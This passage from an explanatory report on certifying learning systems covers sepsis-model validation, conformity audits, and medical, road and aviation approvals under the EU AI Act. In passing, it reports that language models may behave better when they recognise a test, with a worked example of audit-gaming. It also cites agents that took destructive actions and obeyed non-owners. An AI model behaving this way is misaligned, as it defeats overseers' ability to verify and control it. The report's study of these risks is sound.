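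Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. To compare them, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each system:

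| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version beat the first everywhere, and this time the outside results were about as good as Epic's own (0.83 to 0.86). But the settings don't transfer between sites. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used MetroHealth's alert threshold of 35. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

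These newer figures may also be too favourable. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, and the model's alerts could have prompted them to do so. The study found no change in the overall sepsis rate after the switch, which makes a large effect on the count less likely. It also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The study didn't examine whether the alerts saved lives.

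### How a good score can mislead

The formula for the sepsis alert assumes that every case is independent, but repeated measurements of one patient are correlated. Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and half the patients at Michigan had at least 93 scores. If any two scores of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, then 50 scores carry only as much information as about two independent scores (50/(1 + 49 × 0.5)). A maker that counted every score as a separate test would greatly overstate its precision. For software that runs repeatedly, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models the chance of a failure as depending on whether the previous run failed. The assessor then states how much they doubt that the runs are independent.

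The choice of what to count also changes the result. At Michigan, 13% of flagged patients developed sepsis at some point in their stay, but only about 2% of the individual scores above the threshold came within four hours of the onset of sepsis. The second figure is closer to what a nurse would experience if every high score set off an alarm.

Test results can also be too good because of leaked data, which is information the model has during the test but would lack when its prediction is needed. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected one and had little use for a warning. With language models, the leak usually comes from training on web pages that contain the test questions. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan counted 294 research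 papers affected by leaks, across 17 fields.

Even a clean benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, so its test partly measured which patients the hospital later billed for sepsis. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) objects more broadly that a benchmark score describes a model tested under one procedure, whereas people use the model with particular instructions, tools, limits and a fallback for when it fails. He also cites evidence that language models can behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them, in which case a good score is poor evidence of how they behave in use.

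### Conformity as a rate with an expiry date

deVadoss proposes to replace the verdict that a system conforms with a more limited claim: in a stated mix of situations, this exact version fails less often than a stated limit, with a stated confidence, until a stated date. In his main example the limit is 5% and the auditor examines 400 cases. A system exactly at the limit would fail 20 of them on average, but the auditor accepts at most 11, which keeps the chance of wrongly certifying a system at or above the limit below 2.5%.

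A system may recognise tests and behave better on them, so the auditor draws the 400 cases at random from real use. Before use begins, the auditor publishes a coded commitment to its selection, which nobody can read yet and the auditor cannot change later. The system can't behave better on the audited cases because nothing distinguishes them from the rest. deVadoss calculates the pass rates for a system that fails 6% of the time in use, but recognises every ordinary audit case and makes 60% fewer errors on those cases. It would pass an ordinary audit 74% of the time and an audit with a secret selection 0.2% of the time.

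He also shows that a system can pass an audit of its overall error rate and still fail often for a small group. If a system fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of cases, and 2% of the time for everyone else, the 400-case audit still has an 85% chance of certifying it. A separate guarantee for that group would require about 31,200 cases. Repeated testing also creates a risk of false certificates. In a simulation with 24 rounds of certification, some of them for systems exactly at the limit, repeating the same test produced at least one false certificate 23% of the time.

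deVadoss criticises the AI Act for requiring neither a confidence level nor an expiry date. The first point is fair, but the second is only partly right. Article 44 limits a notified body's certificate to five years for Annex I products and four for Annex III systems. Providers that assess themselves have no such limit, however, and neither period depends on how quickly a system's data go out of date.

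All the numerical evidence for the proposal comes from synthetic data, as deVadoss acknowledges. The mathematics doesn't need real data, but the proposal also depends on practical conditions that need testing: someone independent must be able to see real cases and judge whether the system got them right. Doctors can usually do this within days for a sepsis alert. With the CV tool, nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, so recruiters would have to label a new sample for every renewal.

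The expiry date also has to leave time to gather the evidence for the next claim. A hospital with 10,000 patients a year, 2% of whom have sepsis, would take more than eight months to find the 139 cases it needs, so it could renew its claim every year but not every six months. If it checked the results as they came in and stopped once they looked good, it would need a different statistical test. The scheme doesn't work for road deaths, because RAND's 100 cars would need 12.5 years for a single claim, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test miles as evidence only if the software stayed the same throughout.

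## How are learning systems approved in medicine, road transport and aviation?

Regulators in these three fields have mostly adapted existing procedures to learning systems because they could not wait for better ways to test them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises most AI-enabled medical devices because they resemble a device already on the market. Makers of driverless cars will soon have to persuade European authorities with a safety case, while in the United States they certify their own vehicles. Aviation authorities are still writing their rules for learning systems, and want to see how engineers developed a system as well as how it performs. More than 1,600 AI-enabled medical devices have FDA authorisation and thousands of driverless taxis carry passengers, but no airliner is publicly known to depend on a learned component for a function whose failure would be catastrophic.

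### US medicine: comparison with an earlier device

In the most common route to the US market, the 510(k), the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale with the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker needs data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions. A device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate can take the De Novo route, in which the FDA creates a new device type and sets conditions for it. Later products can use that device as their predicate. The riskiest devices, such as those that keep a patient alive, need premarket approval, for which the maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

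The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, up from 1,451 at the end of 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. Most are for radiology (AuntMinnie, *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*). None used generative AI or a large language model (The Medical Futurist, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). The true total is probably higher, because the FDA finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. When the list had 1,247 entries, 1,195 of them (96%) had come through the 510(k) route (FDA Law Blog, *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*).

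The value of an equivalence finding depends on the predicate. In 2023 Urs Muehlematter and colleagues found that more than a third of the AI devices they traced had an immediate predicate without AI. Small losses can also add up over generations. If reviewers each time accepted a sensitivity two percentage points below the predicate's as equivalent, a device five generations later could miss ten more of every hundred cases than the first. The FDA can ask for performance data to prevent this, so the example shows a weakness of the legal test and not what usually happens.

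The published data are thin, though. Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford University examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 devices they found only retrospective studies, in which the maker runs the software on stored cases, and for 93 they found no report of a test at more than one site. In a similar count of 903 devices in 2025, Daniel Windecker and colleagues found clinical performance studies for 505, but only 41 of these were prospective, meaning they followed new patients, and only 12 were randomised.

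Both counts rely on public summaries, which leave out some of what FDA reviewers see. Stored cases can also be a fair test for software that only has to find a fracture on an X-ray, but they are much weaker evidence for a sepsis alert, because its value depends on whether nurses act on it. A sepsis alert may also score well by using orders that doctors have already given, like Epic's first model.

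The FDA has sometimes had better evidence. In 2018 it used the De Novo route to authorise IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. The maker had enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites and fixed its targets in advance. The system found 87.2% of the patients who had the disease, against a target of 85%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the system would have failed if the FDA had applied the target to the lower end of the range.

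US law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions from FDA review, and Epic's first sepsis model went into use without FDA authorisation. In 2022 the FDA published guidance that excludes sepsis alarms from this exemption, and in 2024 it authorised one, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, through the De Novo route.

The FDA published its main guidance on AI-enabled device software as a draft in January 2025. It recommends that makers describe where their training and test data came from, report performance for different groups of patients, explain how staff will use the output and plan monitoring after release. Makers who followed it would fill many of the gaps that Wu and Windecker found. But FDA guidance doesn't bind makers even in its final form, and it can't change the legal test of equivalence.

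### EU medicine: two laws for one device

Before a notified body certifies a sepsis alert under medical-device law, the maker must show through a clinical evaluation that the benefits to patients outweigh the risks. The maker can rely on data from a similar device only under strict conditions. From August 2028, the AI Act's requirements will also apply.

The two laws require different evidence. The AI Act's requirements include representative training data, automatic logs and human oversight, but no test of clinical benefit. An alert could meet the Act's accuracy requirement without helping patients. It could also, in principle, do well in a clinical evaluation at a few hospitals even if its maker had never checked the training data for gaps.

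In June 2025 the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its AI Board published joint guidance on applying the AI Act alongside medical device law. Makers can keep one set of technical documentation and one quality management system for both. High-risk status under the AI Act does not move a device into a higher medical risk class. The guidance predates the July 2026 amendment, so its timetable is out of date.

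In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a more drastic simplification that would move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act would no longer apply to them directly. The July amendment made this change only for machinery.

Device makers favour the move. They already have to manage risks, evaluate clinical data and monitor their products under medical-device law, and a second set of requirements would add work for notified bodies that have struggled with a backlog. Opponents object that medical-device law has no specific rules on representative training data or on bias between groups of patients. Hospitals would also escape the duties that the AI Act places on deployers.

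Aviation has been in Section B from the start, and its experience suggests that replacement rules can take years. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published its first proposal for equivalent rules in November 2025, fifteen months after the Act came into force, and planned a second for the individual fields of aviation. A single procedure for each medical device would be sensible, but if the Act's requirements stopped applying before their replacements were ready, makers could sell devices after August 2028 without meeting either. The Commission must set limits on duplicate duties by August 2027, and these could achieve much of the same saving without that risk.

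### Who approves a driverless car?

In the EU, Japan and many other countries, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The United States relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some of them afterwards, investigates defects and can order recalls. The standards cover brakes, lights and airbags but not driving skill, which the states have traditionally regulated by licensing human drivers.

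No US federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A company can certify a driverless car that has ordinary controls under the same standards as any other car, but it also needs any permits the state requires. California issues separate permits for testing, for driverless operation and for carrying paying passengers, while other states require much less. In July 2026 NHTSA began a year-long consultation on new voluntary guidance.

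The UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules on 24 June 2026, in two texts with the same core technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it and require them to recognise one another's approvals. They are likely to include the EU, Japan and South Korea. The other text is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can choose to turn into national law.

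The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of Regulation 185, its global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles, on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave too early a date, predicting that it would take effect within about a month. The European Union already has its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which combine tests with the manufacturer's evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

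Regulation 185 requires the manufacturer to run a safety management system, which the authority audits, and to submit a safety case with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. It has no fixed list of tests that a car must pass. If the safety case claimed, for example, that the car can cope with a child running out from behind a parked van, the manufacturer would have to show that its scenarios include this one, that its simulator reproduces the car's sensors and brakes accurately enough, and that its simulated results agree with those from the track. The authority reviews the argument and checks whether the manufacturer has overlooked foreseeable situations. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report significant safety events.

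The car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted, but the rules don't express it as a number. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a text proposed for the official guidance. Under that text, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the standard, and no approach would be presumed better than another. How strict the standard is in practice will therefore depend largely on how critically the authority reads the explanation. Because approvals are valid across borders, one lenient authority could let a car into many countries.

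Governments soon listed problems with the text. For a meeting in October 2026, the UK drew up examples of requirements with no matching assessment provision, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles the whole task from perception to decision. Such a system has no separate pedestrian detector for which engineers could set targets, so developers can't build a safety case by showing separately that the detector and the planner work. Investigators would also find it harder to identify the cause of an accident.

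### Do driverless cars crash less than people?

The best independent comparison comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body. Companies must report driverless-car crashes to NHTSA, but for years the reports included minor scrapes that human drivers would not report to the police. The researchers therefore read the accounts of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of them.

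Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver, while people drove about 222 billion miles in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.3 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.1 per million (901,525 police-reported crashes).

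Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but only a large error could reverse the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 200 crashes, so the researchers would have had to dismiss about 140 by mistake. The crash reports are mandatory, but the study isn't completely independent of Waymo. It relies on the company's mileage figures, and two of the three researchers had earlier helped Waymo staff write a checklist for such comparisons.

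The results vary widely by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. The human figures for San Francisco cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. Waymo adjusts its own human benchmark for where its cars drive, and finds 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash, but the choice of benchmark probably explains some of the gap.

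Waymo's own data are more recent and cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. These counts follow from the percentages and differences it publishes:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |

Some Waymo cars had nobody inside to hurt, but this can explain only part of the difference in injuries. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, and their crashes caused injuries less often than those of occupied cars. However, airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which they deployed fell by the same percentage.

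Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its mileage is close to RAND's minimum of 275 million miles, but that minimum applies only if there are no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of waiting vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo's statistics include crashes regardless of fault, so this death counts. The mileage also combines many versions of the software and hardware, so it is better evidence about Waymo's past safety than about the safety of the version now on the road.

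Critics also say the benchmark is too low, as in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). Teoh and colleagues agree that beating an average that includes drunk and aggressive drivers does not make a car safe. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

The same lack of data means that manufacturers can't use crash statistics to check directly whether a system meets the UN's "competent and careful" standard, so they have to rely on simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its own system. It reports that the system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations provide useful evidence about known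 kinds of crash, but they can't reveal new kinds that only a driverless car would cause.

### Aviation: rules before approvals

EASA sorts AI into four levels by how much is left to people. At Level 0 the system gathers and analyses information without any link to decisions. At Level 1 it assists a person, for example by marking the runway on a pilot's display. At Level 2 it makes decisions or acts on its own while a person supervises. At Level 3 it works with little or no human involvement in real time, as a driverless taxi does.

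In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications meant to apply the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. They prepare for Levels 1 and 2, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Level 3 is at an earlier stage. EASA explored Level 3 and systems that learn by trial and error in a draft concept paper in June 2026.

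In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says an authority might ask an applicant to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and link the test results to the safety assessment of the aircraft or service. The authority might also ask the applicant to show that people could realistically perform their role in an emergency, since EASA does not accept a human "in the loop" as a sufficient safeguard.

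The amount of evidence required depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the output. An AI tool may not need its own approval if someone independently checks everything it produces, but it does if people use its output in safety-related work without such a check. For example, an airline could fairly easily introduce a program that suggests extra engine inspections, as long as it kept all the usual ones. It would need much more evidence to use the program to decide which inspections to skip.

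Engineers are also waiting for a common method. ED-324, published in the United States as SAE International's ARP6983, is to be the first international standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE, the European standards body, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with an analysis of trial-and-error learning to follow in mid-2027 (*WG-114*). Until the standard is published, applicants have to agree a method with the authority case by case.

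Approvals have been correspondingly rare. In September 2026 EASA still described assisting pilots and air traffic controllers as a use the industry was exploring. Daedalean's tests of its runway detector with the FAA, the US aviation regulator, did not amount to certification.

Small drones are the main exception. Many use trained networks to avoid obstacles, and US rules let companies fly them commercially without an airworthiness certificate. The FAA limits how much they weigh and how high they fly, and restricts flights over people, so a failure is unlikely to kill anyone. As with a factory robot guarded by a laser scanner, the safety argument doesn't depend on the network being right.

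### What counts as evidence

| Field | Who decides before use | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, US | The FDA | Usually similarity to an earlier device, often with tests on stored cases |
| Medicine, EU | A notified body | Clinical evaluation, and from August 2028 also the AI Act's requirements |
| Roads, under Regulation 185 | A type-approval authority | A safety case, an audit of the manufacturer, and simulated, track and road tests |
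| Roads, US | The manufacturer, subject to state permits | Compliance with vehicle standards that don't cover automated driving |
| Aviation | The aviation authority | Records of development, tests within defined conditions, and a link to the safety assessment |

These differences partly reflect how much harm a failure can do. A radiologist can overrule a bad reading of an X-ray, but a failure in flight may kill passengers before anyone can correct it. Testing can't show that a system fails as rarely as aviation regulators require, so it is reasonable for them to insist on documented development, although the same careful process can still produce networks that behave differently.

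The FDA's reliance on similarity and stored cases is harder to justify. A car crash is easy to notice, and in the United States the company has to report it. If a sepsis alert fails to go off and the patient dies, hospital staff may attribute the death to the illness and not connect it with the software. Because such failures are harder to count than crashes, regulators have more reason to demand good evidence before sale in medicine than in road transport. The FDA could reduce the problem by requiring makers to publish how many patients their software has assessed and how many cases it has missed. Researchers could then compare sepsis alerts in use, much as Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers.

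## What if the system is updated, or built on another company's model?

A conformity assessment covers a system as it was when the provider tested it. But a provider may retrain a learning system every few months, and if the system runs on another company's language model, that company may replace the model at any time. The AI Act requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification, and providers can avoid many reassessments by planning changes in advance. The Act also determines who counts as the provider of a system built on someone else's model, and how much help the model's maker must give that provider.

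### When does a change require a new assessment?

Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. Article 43(4), as the European Commission reproduces it, then requires a new assessment even if the system stays with its current deployer.

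The European Commission's *Recital 128* sets a lower threshold, treating a system as new if a change "may affect" its compliance. It gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. The article prevails, but the difference is smaller than it looks, because a provider usually has to test the new version to know that a change hasn't affected compliance.

For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider "pre-determined" them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Planned retraining by hand is also exempt, because the definition of "substantial modification" covers only changes that were not foreseen or planned in the first assessment. Neither provision specifies how precise the plan must be. "We may retrain the model" is probably too vague, but a plan that fixes the data source,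 the tests and the minimum results would be hard to fault.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), written for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points out that providers can choose strategically how many changes to cover in the first assessment, since covering more means fewer new assessments later. The provider is also the first to decide whether a change is substantial. For a hiring tool, the provider doesn't have to tell any outsider about that decision, and any new assessment is another internal check.

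### Four changes to a hiring tool

Schnurr begins with a fairly clear case. A retailer buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. This is very likely a substantial modification, because the purpose has changed and nobody has tested the new data or feature. Most changes to the supermarket CV tool from earlier sections will be smaller.

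Suppose the tool's maker retrains it every six months on recent applications. If the documentation sets out the data, the tests and the minimum results, a retrained model that passes is a planned change. Without such a plan, the answer depends on how the retraining changed the model. Schnurr notes that even routine retraining can shift performance between demographic groups. The tool already found only 70% of suitable applicants aged 50 or over. The test set contains 80 of these applicants, so a fall to 65% would mean four more missed, which the company could easily attribute to chance.

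If a recruiter raises the shortlist cut-off until recall drops from 90% to 60%, the recall figure in the instructions for use is wrong, even though the code and training data haven't changed. The company can prevent this by testing a range of cut-offs, documenting the results and blocking any cut-off outside that range. A supermarket that bypassed the block would be making the change itself and could become the provider.

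If the tool runs on a language model, the prompt (the company's written instructions to the model) is part of the system. Article 3(23) can apply to a prompt change even if the model's weights stay the same. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt will probably make no difference. Adding "prefer candidates with an unbroken work history" would disadvantage parents and carers and could undo the company's work on bias. An instruction to rank candidates for store manager would change the intended purpose. The company should therefore give every prompt a version number and rerun its 2,000 test applications before releasing a new version.

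The hardest change to plan for is the supplier replacing the underlying model. Even if overall accuracy improves, the remaining errors may fall on different people. The company can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it can only specify in advance the tests that any successor must pass. It is unclear whether that makes the change "pre-determined". An assessor might accept the argument for a minor update but reject it for a switch to a different family of models. If the supplier switched models without notice, the company would be selling a system that nobody had assessed, so a cautious company would get a contract that keeps the old version available until it has tested the new one.

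Even a planned change to one system can make another perform worse. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to alert staff if patients deteriorate on the ward. The second system sets its alarm thresholds partly from the first one's risk estimates. The first system's provider then recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward alarm may now perform worse, although it has not itself been changed, because its provider validated it on the old estimates. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, so neither provider has to repeat its assessment.

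### Is it still the same system?

Recital 128 calls a substantially modified system "a new AI system", which raises the philosophical question of how much a thing can change before it becomes a different thing. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, considers software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the software overnight, repeatedly, for about a month. It also adds fairness constraints and counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for a patient to get a higher priority. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy remains stable, so the provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

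According to Ferrario, a system remains the same over time if it keeps three things. The first is its technical function. The second is its "trustworthiness profile", the commitments (on accuracy, fairness, explanations and so on) that define what it means for the system to work properly. The third is how well it meets those commitments overall. Unless the provider had planned the changes, the triage software fails this test despite its stable accuracy, because the fairness constraints and the explanations altered its profile.

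Ferrario suggests combining the measures into a single indicator with a few broad levels, and considering reassessment when the system drops from one level to another, so that small fluctuations in performance don't end the system's identity and force constant reassessment. A temporary fall in one measure would be tolerable if the others stayed high. This fits the Act badly, because each of its requirements applies separately. A CV tool could not make up for missing older applicants more often by becoming more resistant to attack. The list of commitments is more useful, because a provider could write down a metric and a limit for each one and check them after every change. Ferrario offers the account as a conceptual lens and has not tested it in a real assessment.

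He also points out that the Act has no general test for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. The provider in his example has sold the triage software to twelve institutions. If one hospital finds a fault, the authorities must decide whether the others need the same correction. If local engineers have altered their copies, the authorities can't use the provider's version number to decide this.

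### The FDA's plans for future changes

US medical-device law has a more detailed procedure for agreeing changes in advance. Under a law that Congress passed in December 2022, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without a new submission. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides a plan for AI software into three parts:

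1. **The planned changes.** The maker lists specific changes, such as retraining on data from more hospitals or supporting another brand of scanner. It states whether each change will be automatic, and whether it will be the same for every customer.
2. **The protocol.** The maker sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed beforehand. It may not release a change that fails.
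3. **The impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

A plan for a sepsis alert could allow yearly retraining, as long as sensitivity stayed above a stated minimum on data from hospitals left out of the training data. The plan could not turn an alert for adults into one for newborns, because the device must keep its intended use.

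An early example is Caption Guidance, software that guides a nurse in moving an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. In a study of 240 patients, eight nurses with no previous ultrasound experience obtained pictures good enough to judge the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber in almost 99% of cases. The FDA authorised the software in February 2020 with a plan for future changes, before the law had a special provision for such plans. It also required later devices of the same type to have a similar protocol, with metrics and acceptance criteria.

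Plans of this kind are still uncommon. According to counts in 2025, dozens of AI-enabled devices had an authorised plan, while the FDA's list had more than a thousand entries.

Under the plan, the FDA approves a procedure without seeing what it produces. The maker tests its own retrained model, and patients may encounter the new version before any official has looked at the results. Without a plan, though, officials would not check every update either. US makers already decide for themselves whether many software changes are significant enough to need a new submission, and some may keep an outdated model in use to avoid one. The plan at least sets the pass mark before anyone knows the result, and FDA inspectors can later ask for the records.

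Makers, by contrast, complain that a plan has to be so specific that it covers only modest changes. That restriction seems fair, since the plan lets them skip a review, but it makes plans a poor fit for devices built on a general-purpose model whose next version is unknown. Small losses could also add up over several updates, as they can from one predicate to the next. US law partly prevents this by allowing later devices to use only the originally authorised version as their predicate, not one changed under a plan.

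A company that sells in both markets could reuse much of its American plan as a list of pre-determined changes under the AI Act. It would still have to satisfy EU medical-device law, which has its own rules on when a notified body must approve a change. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* says the combined effect of the AI Act and EU medical-device law is unclear for devices that keep learning.

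### Who becomes the provider?

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer, distributor or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The new provider takes on all of a provider's duties, including the risk file and the declaration of conformity.

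The third way matters most for systems built on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. In Schnurr's example, a company licenses a chat system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs with a carefully written prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has not altered the chat system.

It is less clear whether a company becomes a provider when it gives all its employees a general assistant and some HR staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. Schnurr raises the same doubt about university teachers who use an assistant to write sample answers and then grade students against them by hand. If every such use counted, a huge number of ordinary employers would become providers, but if none did, an employer could avoid the Act by telling its recruiters to paste CVs into a chatbot.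 The Commission could count only uses that the organisation has arranged, for example by supplying a standard prompt for ranking applicants.

The Act also places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and a company that fine-tunes such a model, or trains it further, can become the provider of the modified version. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under the Commission's non-binding threshold, this happens when the company uses more than a third of the original training compute. Few makers of hiring tools will come close to that threshold, so most will be providers of a high-risk system but not of the model inside it.

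### What the upstream company must hand over

The July 2026 amendment made the duties of the original company more specific. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that company ceases to be the provider of the particular system once somebody else has taken over the role under Article 25. It must then cooperate closely with the new provider. Where relevant, this includes:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
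- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

For a recruiting tool, the model's maker might have to disclose that the model's rankings sometimes change with the applicant's name, and let the new provider run its own test job applications on a version of the model that does not change. The term "targeted" access suggests that the provider would not receive a copy of the model.

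The original company owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers may not change its system into a high-risk one. A customer that does so anyway still becomes the provider and has to demonstrate compliance without the original company's help. The opt-out is reasonable for a small developer that never meant its software for hiring or medicine. But it also gives the largest model companies an easy way to avoid the duty, and their smaller customers have little power to negotiate.

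Article 25(4) has no such opt-out. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or other component used in that system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. Components available to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. A supplier whose terms prohibit high-risk uses could argue that it never agreed to supply a high-risk system, and the article doesn't settle that dispute. Companies that break either rule now risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, normally whichever is higher.

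### Systems that the AI Office supervises

If one company or corporate group makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive power to supervise the system's provider. The same applies to AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. For systems built on a company's own model, the amendment leaves several sensitive cases to national authorities. These include regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities or banks.

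The AI Office would supervise a hiring tool that a model company builds on its own model, while a national authority would supervise a competitor's tool built on the same model. A supermarket that uses either tool remains under national supervision. If the supermarket's national authority suspects the model company has broken the rules, it can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

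The AI Office is also responsible for third-party assessment of the systems it supervises before they are sold. In practice, this should apply almost only to biometric systems, because most regulated products are outside its remit and providers check the other Annex III systems themselves. The Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and bill the provider. If the Commission also chooses the notified body, as the wording implies, these providers can no longer choose their own.

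### Why agents strain the scheme

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of steps using tools such as email, databases or a web browser, with little human involvement. The Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent that screens CVs is high-risk like any other hiring tool. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat a system split into modules as one system, and do the same for connected agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

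Under the Act, the provider should define a system's purpose before sale, but the user of a general agent sets a new one with every request. A manager might ask an agent to clear her inbox, and the agent might turn down three job applications in the process. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to such cases because it depends on someone choosing to use the system for a high-risk purpose, and nobody made that choice here.

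Tools make the problem worse. An agent that can use any of five tools at each of ten steps has about 9.8 million possible sequences, and a sixth tool raises that to over 60 million. The new tool may also let the agent cause a different kind of harm, as when an agent that could only rank applicants can now send rejections. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which agents with email, memory and command-line access carried out destructive actions and obeyed people who were not their owners.

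An agent can also behave differently each time it does the same task. This variation is not a modification, because the system itself hasn't changed, and a provider can deal with it by repeating each test and reporting a failure rate. It is hard to distinguish this variation from real change. Suppose an agent shortlists a borderline applicant in 12 of 20 runs in January and 8 of 20 in June. The difference could easily be chance, but if the agent has been keeping notes on past vacancies, those notes might also have made it stricter.

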